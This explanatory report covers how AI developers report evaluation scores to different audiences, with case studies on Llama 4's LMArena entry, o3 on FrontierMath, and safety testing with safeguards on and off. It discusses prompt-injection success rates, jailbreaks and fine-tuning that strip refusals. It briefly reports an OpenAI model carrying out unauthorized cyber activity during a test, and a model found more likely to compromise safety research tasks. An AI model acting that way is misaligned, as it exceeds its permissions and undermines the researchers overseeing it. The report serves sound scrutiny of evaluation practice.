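# How AI developers report different evaluation results to regulators, customers and the public

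## Why one AI model can have several true scores

Companies that develop large AI models, such as Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, test each model before release and report the results to several audiences. Government bodies may receive a confidential file. Business customers get product documentation and contract terms, and everyone else reads what the company puts on its website. The figures in these documents often differ, but they can all be true, because a developer can accurately report either a small number or a large one from the same test of the same model.

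An AI evaluation is a test in which someone runs a model on a set of tasks and grades its outputs. Some evaluations measure capability, such as whether a model can repair a faulty program. Others measure safety, such as how often an attacker can trick a model into leaking private data. A benchmark is a set of tasks that many people use to compare models.

Every score has a metric, an evaluation setting and, usually, a baseline. The metric is the quantity the tester reports, such as the share of tasks solved or of attacks that succeed. The evaluation setting is the set of test conditions: the model version, attempts allowed, computing effort, tools, prompts, subset of tasks and safeguards. The baseline is what the tester compares the score with, such as an earlier model, a rival's model or human experts.

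### How each choice moves the score

A model's score depends partly on the metric. On *FinancialAuditBench* (2026), a benchmark of auditing work, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 passed 69% of the time on a single attempt. Its score rises to 87% if a task counts as solved when any one of eight attempts passes, and drops to 44% if all eight must pass. A researcher who wants to know what the model can do at its best would quote the 87%, while an accounting firm that plans to leave it unsupervised should care about the 44%. The single-attempt score is a poor guide to the all-eight score. Two Chinese models, GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3, both passed 29% of the time on one attempt, but when all eight attempts had to pass, GLM-5.2 scored 16% and Kimi K3 scored zero.

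The choice of metric can even move a model from last place to first. *Bank-World* (2026) gives results for three models that each tried 25 banking tasks eight times. In one of its settings, Grok solved 80% of the tasks at least once, Gemini 76% and Opus 68%. But Opus was much more consistent, solving 24% of the tasks on all eight attempts, against 4% for Grok and none for Gemini.

When a second AI model grades the results, as is common in safety tests, its mistakes also distort the score. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) shows how to calculate the effect. The expected reported success rate is the true success rate times the share of real successes that the judge catches, plus the true failure rate times the share of failures that it wrongly counts as successes. In the paper's example, attackers truly succeed half the time against each of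 two systems, and the judge is right 80% of the time on both. The reported rates are still 60% and 46%, because the judge misses successes and miscounts failures at different rates on the two systems.

A model's score also depends on the test setting, including the scaffold, which is the software that gives the model tools and organizes its work into steps. *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (Starace, 2026) tested five models on the same general-assistant questions under three scaffolds. For Claude Opus 4.7 on the harder questions, the best and worst scaffolds were 28 percentage points apart, though one of the three came with a different web tool, so the scaffold may not explain the whole gap. The gap also depends on how the tester treats failed runs. It was 28 points after Starace excluded runs affected by a software defect, but 14 when failed runs were counted as wrong answers.

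More computing effort raises scores a lot on some tests and hardly at all on others. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) gave six models far larger budgets of tokens (the fragments of text a model reads and writes) than testers usually allow. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert questions across many disciplines, raising the budget from 64,000 tokens to 5 million added about 12 points on average. On HealthBench, a medical test, a much larger increase added 0.3 points. Letting models resubmit answers to the exam added 9 points when they got no feedback and 25 when the tester told them whether each answer was right. Users rarely have someone to check answers for them, so the higher figure is a fair measure of what the model can reach with help but a poor forecast of ordinary use.

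The wording of the prompt can matter as much. *Benchmarking locally hosted language models for journal editorial work* (2026) reports that one small model scored 4 out of 40 with an open-ended prompt, repeating a single finding 358 times. The same model scored 19 when the prompt included a checklist and 22 when the task was divided into areas. A different model did worse with the added structure.

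This effort to draw out a model's best performance is called elicitation. A low score may mean that the model is weak or that the tester did not try very hard, and readers cannot tell which from the score alone. The last part of the setting is safeguards. A developer can test a model without its refusal training, filters and monitoring (a safeguards-off result) or with the protections that ordinary users meet (a safeguards-on result).

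Finally, how good a score looks depends on the baseline it is compared with. In July 2026 Anthropic published test results for Claude Opus 5 against prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in material the model reads, such as an email or a web page. In coding work, 0.56% of the attempts succeeded. That looks like a twelvefold improvement on Claude Opus 4.8 (7.03%), but it also makes Opus 5 look almost twice as easy to attack as Claude Sonnet 5, another Anthropic model (0.31%).

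Some differences between scores come from chance alone. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, a guide from Canada's innovation and industry department (ISED), gives the example of a model that answers 83 of 100 questions correctly. The 95% confidence interval runs from 74% to 89%, so a rival that answers 87 correctly may be no better.

### One attempt or a hundred

The number of attempts can turn a reassuring figure into an alarming one while the model stays exactly the same. Suppose an attack succeeds with probability p each time, and suppose the attempts are independent, so that the result of one does not change the odds of the next. One attempt fails with probability 1 − p, and k attempts all fail with probability (1 − p)^k. The chance of at least one success is therefore:

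1 − (1 − p)^k

If each attempt at an attack has an independent 5% chance of success, the chance of at least one success is 40% in ten attempts and 99.4% in a hundred. A developer could say the attack fails 95% of the time and a critic could say it nearly always works eventually, and both would be telling the truth.

Chouldechova and colleagues found this confusion in published research. One study compared two ways of getting Meta's Llama 2 model to comply with harmful requests and reported success rates of 89% and 31%. The method that scored 89% had 392 tries at each request, while the other had one. A method with a 1% chance of success per try will succeed at least once in 392 tries about 98% of the time, so the comparison is close to meaningless.

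Real attempts are not independent, so the formula can be badly wrong. Gray Swan, a security firm, tested Claude Opus 4.5 with attacks that had already worked on several models. Anthropic's documentation for the model includes a chart of the attacks' success rates after one, ten and a hundred attempts. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives these rates as 4.7%, 33.6% and 63%. Starting from 4.7%, the formula predicts 38% after ten attempts, which is close to the measured rate, and 99% after a hundred, which is far too high.

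Much of the shortfall probably comes from differences between targets. If half of the test scenarios are unbreakable and each attempt on the other half succeeds 10% of the time, the average success rate on one attempt is 5%, as before. The attacker breaks about 33% of the scenarios after ten attempts and about 50% after a hundred. Further attempts cannot raise the rate above 50%, because the remaining scenarios are unbreakable.

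Repeated attempts at the same prompt also tend to produce similar responses, so a second attempt often adds little. *UpSkill* (2026) offers a rough correction, which is to divide the number of attempts, k, by 1 + (k − 1)ρ, where ρ is the correlation between the outcomes of any two attempts. With a modest correlation of 0.1, a hundred attempts are equivalent to about nine independent ones.

Learning can instead raise the odds of success as an attack goes on, because a human or automated attacker studies each failure and improves the next attempt. But Anthropic points out that real attackers usually cannot practise on the exact system they mean to attack, and that every extra attempt raises the risk of detection. Someone therefore has to test the hundred-attempt success rate, because nobody can calculate it from the one-attempt rate.

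The Opus 5 coding test produced two accurate scores that are far apart. The attacker had 200 attempts at each of 40 scenarios. Roughly 45 of the 8,000 attempts succeeded, a rate of 0.56%. Those successes were spread across 13 scenarios, so the attacker succeeded at least once in about a third of the scenarios. Anthropic published both figures in the same table.

### Who reads the results, and what they have to decide

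| Reader | Decision | Main documents |
|---|---|---|
| Regulators | Whether a model is dangerous enough to need stronger safeguards, an investigation or limits on its release | Confidential reports |
| Customers | Whether to buy a product, which work to trust it with and what protection to add | Contracts and product documentation |
| The public | Whether to use and trust a model, and what rules to ask for | System cards and launch posts |
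| Investors | What the company is worth | Financial filings and presentations, plus the public documents |

A regulator worried about catastrophe needs to know what a skilled and persistent person could get out of a model, so testing requires strong elicitation and many attempts. Developers that have signed the EU Code of Practice for general-purpose AI give the European AI Office a Model Report on each high-risk model.

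Customers need results for the specific product they are buying, set up as they will use it. VentureBeat drew this lesson from Anthropic's figures for Claude Opus 4.6. In one coding environment, prompt injection never succeeded in 200 attempts. When the model operated a computer through its graphical interface, with extended reasoning on and no added safeguards, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time, and the rate rose to 78.6% by the 200th attempt. A company buying a coding assistant and a company buying a desktop assistant therefore need different figures, even though both are buying the same model.

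The public gets two quite different documents. A system card (some developers call it a model card) sets out a model's capability and safety tests, often in a hundred pages or more. A launch post is closer to an advertisement. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) opens with two open problems in black-hole physics that the models solved and a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem that they formalized in 30 hours. According to the post, Fable and Mythos are one underlying model under two names. Fable has strong cybersecurity and biology safeguards and is open to everyone, while Mythos is for organizations that Anthropic has approved. So a score for "the model" may not describe the version a reader can use. To make clear what it tested, Artificial Analysis, an independent tester, puts the effort level in its page title: *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)*. The model scored 65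 on the firm's index at that level.

ISED also recommends different levels of detail for different readers, but it sorts readers by how far they can be trusted with dangerous information. Its three groups are the public, governments and other trusted bodies, and the system's developers or owners. Business customers do not clearly fit into any of these groups. They have the most practical use for detailed results, but they would get only what the public gets unless they count as system owners.

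### Four situations that look alike from outside

A developer may give two readers different figures for the same model without misleading either, because the figures suit different decisions. The best evidence of this is that the developer states the metric and setting beside each figure, can produce both figures from the same records, and would show either reader the other's figure. Anthropic's table for Opus 5 easily meets these conditions.

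In other cases a developer withholds a figure because it is dangerous or commercially secret. ISED lists good reasons to withhold information: test questions about weapons, working attack methods, and test sets that would lose their value if they leaked into later models' training data. These are mostly reasons to hide a test's content. A developer can keep its attack prompts secret and still publish how often they worked. Claims of commercial secrecy are harder for outsiders to check. A credible claim of secrecy includes an open statement that something is missing and why, and ideally a trusted body has seen the whole result. The claim is also more credible if the developer withholds good results as often as bad ones.

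Selective reporting means choosing which metrics, settings or results to publish because of how they look, though every figure may be correct. *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, from the Norwegian research institute Simula, makes a similar complaint. The UK government's AI testers had found Mythos 5 about seven times more likely than older versions to compromise safety research tasks, and the CAISS researchers object that Anthropic gave this and other setbacks little prominence beneath a reassuring headline. Anthropic's summary called the model's resistance to attack broadly comparable to that of two predecessors and highlighted the best result yet on an outside prompt-injection benchmark. Because the card included the setbacks, the dispute is about emphasis, a much milder charge than concealment.

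A flattering figure may also be the right one for its reader, so motive is hard to prove from a single document. Better evidence is whether the developer chose the metric before seeing the results and whether it keeps reporting the metric after a bad year. In 2026, Anthropic stopped reporting one Gray Swan benchmark on which its models had scored at or near the maximum for several releases, and replaced it with a harder test. A developer that dropped benchmarks just as its scores fell would deserve more suspicion.

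A false figure is one that does not match what happened in the test. Outsiders can rarely catch one, because they would have to inspect the original records or repeat the test under the same settings. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) examined about 100,000 published results and found that 96.5% of the distinct model-and-metric combinations lacked at least one basic detail needed to repeat the test. For 98.2% of model-and-benchmark pairs, only one party had reported a score. Where several organizations had reported on the same metric, their scores differed by more than the researchers' 5% threshold in about half the cases. Because a scaffold or a token budget can change a score so much, a mismatch of that size is a reason to ask for the settings, but it is far from proof that somebody made up a number.

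### A comparison from accounting

Companies face a similar problem when they report profit, and have dealt with it for longer. US companies must calculate profit under standard rules called generally accepted accounting principles, or GAAP. Many also publish a non-GAAP measure, which adds items to the nearest GAAP figure or removes them. Suppose a company has a GAAP loss of $10 million after counting $25 million of pay that it gave its staff in shares. If it excludes that pay, it has a non-GAAP profit of $15 million, and both figures are true. Under a US rule called Regulation G, the company must also publish a reconciliation, a table showing each step from the GAAP figure to its own, so that readers who think share-based pay is a real cost can put it back.

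## Launch scores and the model customers received: Llama 4 and o3

When Meta launched its Llama 4 models and OpenAI announced o3, neither company had to explain any difference between the score it announced and the score of the product that followed. Outsiders later worked out most of the differences. Both announced scores were probably accurate for some version of the model, but customers received a different version. OpenAI's score dates from December 2024 and Meta's from April 2025, and newer models overtook both systems long ago.

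### Llama 4 on the LMArena leaderboard

LMArena (earlier Chatbot Arena, now just Arena) is a website where visitors type a prompt, read answers from two unnamed models and vote for the one they prefer. The site converts the votes into ratings with a statistical method, the Bradley-Terry model. If model A has the rating R_A and model B has R_B, then, ignoring ties, A should win with probability:

1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A) / 400))

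A lead of 20 points corresponds to winning about 53% of the votes, and a lead of 100 points to about 64%.

On April 5, 2025, Meta released Llama 4 Maverick for anyone to download. Meta's launch post, *The Llama 4 herd* (2025), praised Maverick's ratio of performance to cost and cited a rating of 1417 for "an experimental chat version". The Verge's *Meta got caught gaming AI benchmarks* (2025) reports that this version quickly took second place on the leaderboard. But people who tried Maverick elsewhere found it noticeably worse than its rank suggested.

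LMArena responded within days by publishing more than 2,000 of the head-to-head comparisons. The model's answers were long and heavily formatted, with a lot of emoticons, according to The Decoder (2025). In a statement reproduced by the programmer Willison (2025), LMArena said that Meta "should have made it clearer" that the entry was "a customized model to optimize for human preference", and that LMArena would tighten its own policies. LMArena then added the downloadable version, which ranked 32nd by April 12.

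The drop from second to 32nd exaggerates the difference between the two versions, because neighboring models on the leaderboard are often only a few points apart. The Decoder noted that some older models ranked above widely used Claude models at the time. Still, the two versions clearly differed. With LMArena's "style control" setting, which adjusts ratings for answer length and formatting, the experimental version dropped only to fifth. So either the customization went beyond length and formatting, or the adjustment misses some of what voters like, such as a friendlier tone.

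Meta explained that it tries many variants and that this one was optimized for chat. Despite its headline, Heise's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* reports that LMArena's rules did not specifically forbid customized models and that Meta had put the word "Experimental" in the entry's name. But Meta did not disclose that the 1417 score belonged to a different version from the one it was giving away. Ahmad Al-Dahle, Meta's head of generative AI, also responded to two separate complaints. He denied that Meta had trained on test questions, and he blamed the model's uneven quality on services that were still adjusting their Llama 4 software.

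In January 2026 Yann LeCun, Meta's departing chief AI scientist, told the Financial Times that Llama 4's "results were fudged a little bit". According to The Decoder's *You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do*, LeCun said the team had used different models for different benchmarks, and that Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's CEO, had lost confidence in everyone involved. The first claim suggests that the practice went beyond one leaderboard. But LeCun had also said that he had almost nothing to do with Meta's language models after the first Llama, so his remarks are weaker evidence than an admission from the team would be. *The Benchmark Trap* (Branford and Kraft, 2026) calls the episode "admitted manipulation", which is stronger than LeCun's own words.

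The released model performed respectably. *Llama 4 Maverick*, a page by the research institute Epoch AI, ranks it 15th of 101 models at its release on an index that combines many benchmarks. A customer who chose Maverick because a Meta chat model was second in the world would have been disappointed, though careful readers had at least a warning in the words "experimental chat version". The case fits selective reporting better than falsification.

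### Picking the best of 27

Meta had tested many more versions than the one it promoted. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) analyzed about 2 million LMArena comparisons, covering 243 models from 42 providers between January 2024 and April 2025. To find unannounced models, they also collected 5,800 comparisons in early 2025 and recorded the anonymous models' answers to questions about their identity. They counted 27 private variants from Meta in the run-up to Llama 4, 10 from Google and none from academic labs. LMArena's separate image leaderboard had another 16 from Meta, bringing Meta's total to 43.

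LMArena let providers test variants privately and publish only the one they preferred. This can raise a score even when all the variants are equally good. Each rating comes from a limited number of votes, so some variants get lucky, and a provider that picks the highest rating is partly picking the luck. If N equally good variants each have a rating with the same standard error, and the errors are independent and follow a bell curve, the best rating is expected to be:

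true rating + m(N) × standard error

Here m(N) is the expected largest value among N random draws from a standard normal distribution. With a standard error of 10 rating points, the results are:

| Variants tested | m(N) | Expected overstatement of the best one |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 points |
| 3 | 0.85 | 8 points |
| 10 | 1.54 | 15 points |
| 27 | 2.00 | 20 points |
| 50 | 2.25 | 22 points |

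Most of the benefit comes from the first ten variants. A 20-point bonus wins a model few extra votes, but it can move the model up many places when scores are close. IT之家's *AI大模型周榜* (2026), a Chinese technology site's weekly summary of the leaderboard, showed only 15 points between seventh place and 22nd in its November edition.

Singh and colleagues tested the effect on the real leaderboard. They entered two identical copies of Aya-Vision-8B, a small model from the AI company Cohere, without telling LMArena they were identical. The copies scored 1052 and 1069, and four other models ranked between them. They also entered two different versions of the larger Aya-Vision-32B, which scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models in between.

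LMArena objected that the identical copies' ratings had overlapping confidence intervals. This is correct, since each interval extended about 20 points either way and a 17-point gap is well within chance. But it hardly answers the complaint that a provider can use chance differences to gain four places on the leaderboard. The 38-point gap is harder to interpret. It is at the edge of what chance would produce, so one version may really have been better at winning votes.

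The two sides disagreed most about the size of the bonus. Singh and colleagues' paper gives incompatible results for its simulation, with a bonus of about 100 points from ten variants in one passage and about 50 points from twenty in another. LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* dismissed the 100-point figure as the product of an arbitrary assumption about how widely the variants' scores were spread. LMArena's own simulation, which started from real votes, produced a bonus of about 11 points after 50 variants and 3,000 votes.

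LMArena's published margins allow a rough check. In August 2026, Claude Fable 5 had a rating of 1509, plus or minus 6, from 17,799 votes, according to IT之家. If that margin is a 95% interval, the standard error was about 3 points. Standard errors shrink with the square root of the number of votes, so after 3,000 votes it would have been about 7.5. The best of 27 equally good variants would then be rated about 15 points too high. This is closer to LMArena's 11 than to 100, so luck alone probably adds 10 to 20 points in the early weeks.

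A larger gain requires variants that differ in true quality, and LMArena does not object to developers choosing the best of them. Its technical note, *Feedback on Figure 7*, distinguishes choosing a lucky score from choosing a better model, and argues that helping developers choose a better model "is part of a benchmark's job". If the variants' true ratings and the measurement error each have a standard deviation of 10 points, the top scorer among 27 will score about 28 points above the average variant, and about half of that lead will be real.

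The half due to luck also shrinks as new votes arrive. If a model's rating rests on 3,000 test votes, the overstatement falls to half its original size after 3,000 new votes and to a tenth after 27,000. LMArena is right that a long-running rating has little selection bias, but launch posts use the launch-day rating, when the bias is near its largest.

LMArena's second defense was that it publishes a score only for the model a provider releases. Simon Willison objected that this does not address the main issue, since a provider can still test dozens of models and quietly drop the rest. Maverick was also an exception to the rule, because Meta had not released the version rated 1417.

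Access to private testing is also in dispute. Singh and colleagues described an unstated policy that favored a few large companies. LMArena replied that it had published its policy in March 2024, that any provider could submit as many variants as capacity allowed, and that big labs submit more models because they build more. It added that it had tested nine unreleased models for Cohere since the start of 2025. Several of the paper's authors disclosed that they work at Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard. They said that Cohere had submitted no private variants before the study, which began after one of Cohere's models seemed to appear in too few comparisons.

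Private variants also bring in data, because each model on the leaderboard receives real prompts from users. Singh and colleagues estimated that Google and OpenAI had each received about a fifth of all the data. To measure the effect of this data, they trained versions of one model on mixes containing different shares of it. Raising the share from zero to 70% increased the model's win rate on ArenaHard, a related benchmark, from 23.5% to 49.9%. LMArena pointed out that ArenaHard uses 500 fixed prompts and an AI judge, so the gain on the live leaderboard remains unmeasured. Some gain there seems likely, though, because the paper reports a 98.6% correlation between ArenaHard results and the leaderboard.

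LMArena objected that the paper put open models' share of the data at 8.8%, when the official figure was 40.9%. Most of the gap comes from how "open" is defined. The paper lists fully open-source models (8.9%) separately from models whose weights anyone can download (29.7%), and together these make up 38.6%.

Singh and colleagues wanted LMArena to publish every private score permanently and suggested a limit of three variants at a time. LMArena planned a milder remedy. It would state openly that everyone may test several variants, and if a provider had tested more than ten at once, it would mark the score as "provisional" until 2,000 new votes arrived after release. With a standard error of 10 points, a limit of three would cut the expected overstatement from 20 points to 8. Publishing all the scores would be better, because readers could correct for the overstatement themselves.

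### o3 on FrontierMath

OpenAI's o3 was a reasoning model, which works through a problem at length before it answers. The company announced it in December 2024 with a result on FrontierMath, a set of original math problems that can take mathematicians hours or days. *OpenAI’s o3 AI model scores lower*, Business Ghana's reprint of a TechCrunch report, quotes Mark Chen, OpenAI's research chief, as saying that every other model scored below 2%, while o3 could exceed 25% "in aggressive test-time compute settings". OpenAI released o3 on April 16, 2025. Two days later Epoch AI, which had created FrontierMath, reported that the released model scored about 10% in its own test (Crouse, 2025, *OpenAI’s o3*).

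The lower figure was less surprising than the headlines suggested because, as Epoch's lead mathematician, Glazer, pointed out, the December announcement contained two scores for o3, one of at most 10% and one of at least 25%. Epoch did not know how OpenAI had obtained the higher score. Glazer guessed that it came from some mix of extreme computing effort, tools, scaffolding and majority voting, in which a model answers many times and submits its most common answer. OpenAI had therefore published a score close to what customers would get, but people remembered the other one, which was more than twice as high.

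The December and April tests differed in at least three ways: OpenAI had changed the model, it had reduced the computing effort, and the benchmark had grown. According to a version history on the wiki systems-analysis.ru, the set that OpenAI used for its o3 figure had 180 problems, and the benchmark had 300 by the end of February 2025.

The new problems cannot explain the whole gap. A score of 25% on 180 problems is 45 correct answers. If the larger set contained all the earlier problems and o3 failed all 120 new ones, it would still have scored 45 out of 300, or 15%. To score only 10%, it must also have done worse on the original problems, which suggests that the new version, the smaller amount of computing or different tools lowered its score.

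Another benchmark, ARC-AGI-1, provides better evidence about the change of version. It tests whether a model can infer the rule behind a visual puzzle from a few examples. *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub*, published by the nonprofit ARC Prize, reports that a preview of o3 tested in December scored 75.7% within the leaderboard's cost limit and 87.5% with 172 times as much computing. The released model scored 41% at low effort and 53% at medium effort when ARC Prize tested it in April.

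OpenAI confirmed to ARC Prize that the released o3 was a different model from the preview ARC Prize had tested. According to ARC Prize's *Analyzing o3 and o4-mini with ARC-AGI* (2025), OpenAI had tuned the released model for chat and other products, added the ability to read images and reduced the available compute. OpenAI had also trained the preview on 75% of the ARC-AGI-1 dataset, but did not train the released model directly on it. Because several things changed at once, nobody outside OpenAI can say how much each contributed to any difference in scores. ARC Prize added a note to its December article saying that the released model was not the one it had tested.

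OpenAI's relationship with FrontierMath was a further problem. Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* explained that OpenAI had commissioned and owned 300 of the benchmark's problems. The company had the problems and solutions, except for a set of 50 still in preparation, for which it would receive only the problems. Epoch needed OpenAI's permission to disclose the company's involvement and received it only shortly before the o3 announcement. Many of the mathematicians who wrote the problems had not known who was paying. Rival developers could not see the problems and solutions without OpenAI's written consent.

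OpenAI promised not to train on the problems, but The Decoder reported that the agreement was only verbal. Branford and Kraft go too far in arguing that such a deal "invalidates the very idea of AI evaluation", since Epoch could publish results for any model and did publish the unflattering 10%. If OpenAI had trained o3 on the answers, the released model would probably also have done better, though the change of version weakens this inference. The more realistic worry is that a company with the problems and solutions can keep its promise not to train on them and still try out prompts, tools and computing budgets until it finds the combination that scores best.

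FrontierMath scores from 2024 and 2025 are no longer comparable with new ones. In June 2026, Epoch AI released a second version of the benchmark that addressed errors in 42% of the problems, according to *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*. Despite its low April score, o3 ranked first of 107 models at its release and 83rd of 240 in 2026, according to Epoch AI's *o3* page.

### A smaller denominator

A developer can also raise a score by leaving tasks out. When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, it reported a score of 74.9% on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 software repairs, but had run only 477 of them. The score would be 71.5% if GPT-5 failed all 23 omitted tasks and 76.1% if it solved them all. OpenAI disclosed that it used a subset. The range is narrow, but it could change the ranking of two models whose scores are a point or two apart.

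The effect grows quickly as more tasks are left out. At its highest effort setting, o3 returned answers to only 37 of 100 ARC-AGI-1 puzzles and got 82% of those right. It would have scored about 30% if the missing answers had counted as failures. ARC Prize found that o3 tended to return answers to the easier puzzles first, so the 37 were not a fair sample, and it kept the result off its leaderboard. At medium effort, o3 returned 93 answers, and ARC Prize counted the other seven as wrong.

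### A test for inflated scores

These cases might suggest that developers routinely exaggerate, but the best direct check found otherwise. Epoch AI took one leading model from each of eight developers and compared the developer's score on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, with the score from its own test. For each model it calculated:

z = (developer's score − Epoch's score) / Epoch's standard error

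A difference is significant at the 5% level if its z is above 1.96 or below −1.96. None of the eight differences was near either threshold. GPT-5 scored 85.7% according to OpenAI and 84.5% according to Epoch. Llama 4 Maverick had one of the two largest gaps, with a reported score of 69.8% against Epoch's 67% and a z of 1. Mistral Large had a gap of about the same size in the other direction, though its "reported" score came from a third party whose result Mistral had endorsed.

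The test would miss small exaggerations. Epoch's standard errors ranged from 2 to 3.2 points, so a gap had to reach about 4 to 6 points to be statistically significant. A single model's score would have to be inflated by roughly 6 to 9 points for the test to have an 80% chance of detecting it.

Across the eight results, the developers' scores averaged 0.7 points higher than Epoch's. If the errors are independent, the 95% interval for that average runs from about −1.2 to +2.5 points. Large, systematic inflation on GPQA is therefore unlikely, though an average exaggeration of a point or two would fit the data. Because both sides used the same questions, comparing answers question by question could probably detect smaller gaps, but developers rarely publish their models' individual answers.

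The result also covers only the risk that a developer misstates a score others can easily check. GPQA questions have fixed answers and the test is cheap to repeat, so a developer that inflated its score would probably get caught. Maverick passed Epoch's check even though Meta was advertising a different version's LMArena rating. Epoch included only one model from each company and did not examine which benchmarks the companies left out of their announcements. Its finding is good evidence that developers seldom misstate easily checked scores, but much weaker evidence of how they choose which scores to publish. Studies of companies' earnings exclusions examine that kind of choice in more detail.

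### What continues in 2026

Labels on the Arena leaderboard have improved. In November 2026, most of the leading entries showed their effort setting, as in "Gemini 4 Neon (High)" and "Claude Fable 5.2 (Max)". Some entries are still previews of models, such as Alibaba's qwen3.7-max-preview, which held 22nd place in August, though its name at least identifies it as a preview.

Testing several variants before a launch is still normal, and LMArena has defended the practice as useful. Outsiders cannot easily tell how often developers still choose the best of many variants, because the other variants' scores stay private. OpenAI still has exclusive access to part of FrontierMath.

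Developers also continue to choose which results to promote. *GardenBench* (Cummins-Mburu, Garcia Mejia and colleagues, 2026) notes that Anthropic's highlights for Claude Fable 5 included BioMysteryBench, a biology benchmark Anthropic had built itself. A company may have good reasons to write its own test, especially when older ones have become too easy, but outsiders then have no earlier results from other testers for comparison.

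A developer can also change a model after launch, so that the published scores no longer describe it. Cummins-Mburu and colleagues ran about a hundred everyday tasks on leading models each day. In a trial from July 20 to 28, 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol appeared to perform worse within days, and on July 29 OpenAI announced that it had changed the model. The trial was short and the tasks were simple, so it is weak evidence about how much worse the model became. But by the end of the month, a customer who had bought access because of the launch scores was using a model that OpenAI had changed since producing those scores.

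## Safety results with safeguards on and off

Customers of Llama 4 and o3 received a different version of the model from the one that produced the announced scores. Safety testers deliberately create a similar difference by testing a model both with its safeguards off, to learn what it could do if misused, and with them on, to learn how it will behave for the public. The two results can differ greatly and are easy to confuse.

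### What each result measures

A model usually has several layers of protection. Refusal training changes the model itself so that it declines dangerous requests. Classifiers and monitors are separate programs that scan a conversation and can block it. The developer can also ban accounts or reserve the riskiest abilities for vetted customers.

A safeguards-off result estimates what people could do with a model if they got past its safeguards. *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* (Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues, 2025) describes three ways to do so. An attacker can write a jailbreak, a prompt that gets around the model's refusal training. They can also fine-tune the model, training it further on examples that undo its refusals. Or they can steal the weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, and run it without the developer's filters. If the developer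 publishes the weights, nobody needs to steal them, so the safeguards-off result is the one that matters.

Safeguards may also be off when the developer uses the model internally. In 2026 an OpenAI model carried out unauthorized cyber activity during a hacking test. The company calls this the Hugging Face incident, after a site for sharing AI models, and later wrote that the safeguards on its public products would probably have prevented it. An evaluation with safeguards on would not have measured this risk.

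A result with safeguards on estimates what an ordinary user can get out of the model, including one who tries known jailbreaks. Results with safeguards on or off are minimums, because testers may fail to draw out everything the model can do and cannot try jailbreaks that nobody has invented yet.

Either result can mislead on its own. If a model can plan a serious attack with its safeguards off, readers may wrongly conclude that any subscriber can get the plan. If a model refuses 99% of dangerous requests with its safeguards on, readers may conclude that it is harmless, even though theft or a good jailbreak could make it dangerous. Bowen and colleagues also point to a less obvious case, in which a model agrees to dangerous requests but is too weak to help much. Such a model may be safe to release, but its developer should not rely on the same safeguards for a stronger model.

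### What developers disclosed in early 2025

Bowen and colleagues at the research organization FAR.AI reviewed what the leading developers had published by March 2025 and found that few had reported safety results both with safeguards on and with them off.

| Developer and model | Safeguards off | Safeguards on | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, o1 | Yes | Yes | None comparable to the others |
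| Anthropic, Claude 3 and 3.5 | Yes | No | No definition of its "low-refusal" test version |
| Google, Gemini 1.5 | No | Yes | No specific refusal rates |
| Meta, Llama 3.1 | Unclear | Unclear | One vague sentence on weapons risks |

Google's reporting gap was probably the most serious for a closed model. Its cloud service let customers fine-tune Gemini 1.5 on any data they liked, so they could easily remove the only protections Google had reported on. In its cybersecurity tests, Meta described some models as running "without guardrails", but those models still refused requests, so their scores may have understated what they could do. Government and other outside testers mostly examined models with the safeguards on, possibly because developers gave them no other versions.

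The researchers then tried to produce both kinds of result themselves for four models. They had no access to versions with safeguards off, so they estimated dangerous knowledge with about 400 multiple-choice chemistry questions that the models rarely refused. To test the models with safeguards on, they rewrote some of the questions as openly dangerous requests and counted how often each model complied. OpenAI's o1 and GPT-4o looked equally risky on the knowledge test, where both answered 70–75% of the questions correctly, but GPT-4o complied with about half of the dangerous requests and o1 with only 10–15%.

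The experiment is a good illustration but a poor safety assessment. It used only 39 dangerous requests, so GPT-4o's 50% result has a margin of error of about 16 points. *Mind the Mitigation Gap* (2025), a later summary by the same researchers, describes the cutoffs of 60% accuracy and 20% compliance as arbitrary. If the accuracy cutoff were 80%, none of the four models would count as dangerously capable.

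One proposal would require developers to give approved government bodies their safety results with safeguards on and off, along with access to the model without safeguards. The government body would then write a summary for the public. If security concerns prevented developers from publishing more, they would at least have to say publicly whether a model had crossed a stated danger threshold.

One objection to reporting both results is that a developer needs only one convincing reason why its model is safe. If the model is too weak to do harm, nobody needs to know how well it refuses harmful requests, and if the safeguards are reliable, nobody needs to know what the model could do without them. Bowen and colleagues reply that both results help with planning for stronger models and for safeguards that fail. This reply is more persuasive for strong models than for weak ones. Once a developer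 concedes that its model is dangerous without safeguards, its case for safety depends entirely on safeguards that testers can never fully check, so readers need to know how bad a failure would be.

### What has changed since

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports results with safeguards on and off, and it usually states which safeguards were on in each test. OpenAI kept its safeguards on when it tested the model's behavior with users under 18. It ran some biology tests on a "helpful-only" version that does not refuse. It ran its main jailbreak tests with refusal training but without classifiers, so "safeguards off" can mean that only some safeguards are off.

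This partial setting matters a lot in one test of laboratory know-how, a set of 60 multiple-choice questions. Astra scored 63.33%, well below OpenAI's warning threshold of 80%, but it had refused many of the questions. When OpenAI counted every refusal as correct, the score rose to 90%. That works out to about 38 correct answers, 16 refusals and 6 wrong answers. Leaving out the refused questions gives 38 out of 44, or 86%. SecureBio, a nonprofit that also tested Astra, scores its own knowledge tests this way.

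OpenAI used the 90% figure to judge the risk. This is the cautious choice, since it assumes that Astra knew the answer to every question it refused. But a developer that published only whether the model had crossed the threshold, the minimum that Bowen and colleagues proposed, could have truthfully said either yes or no.

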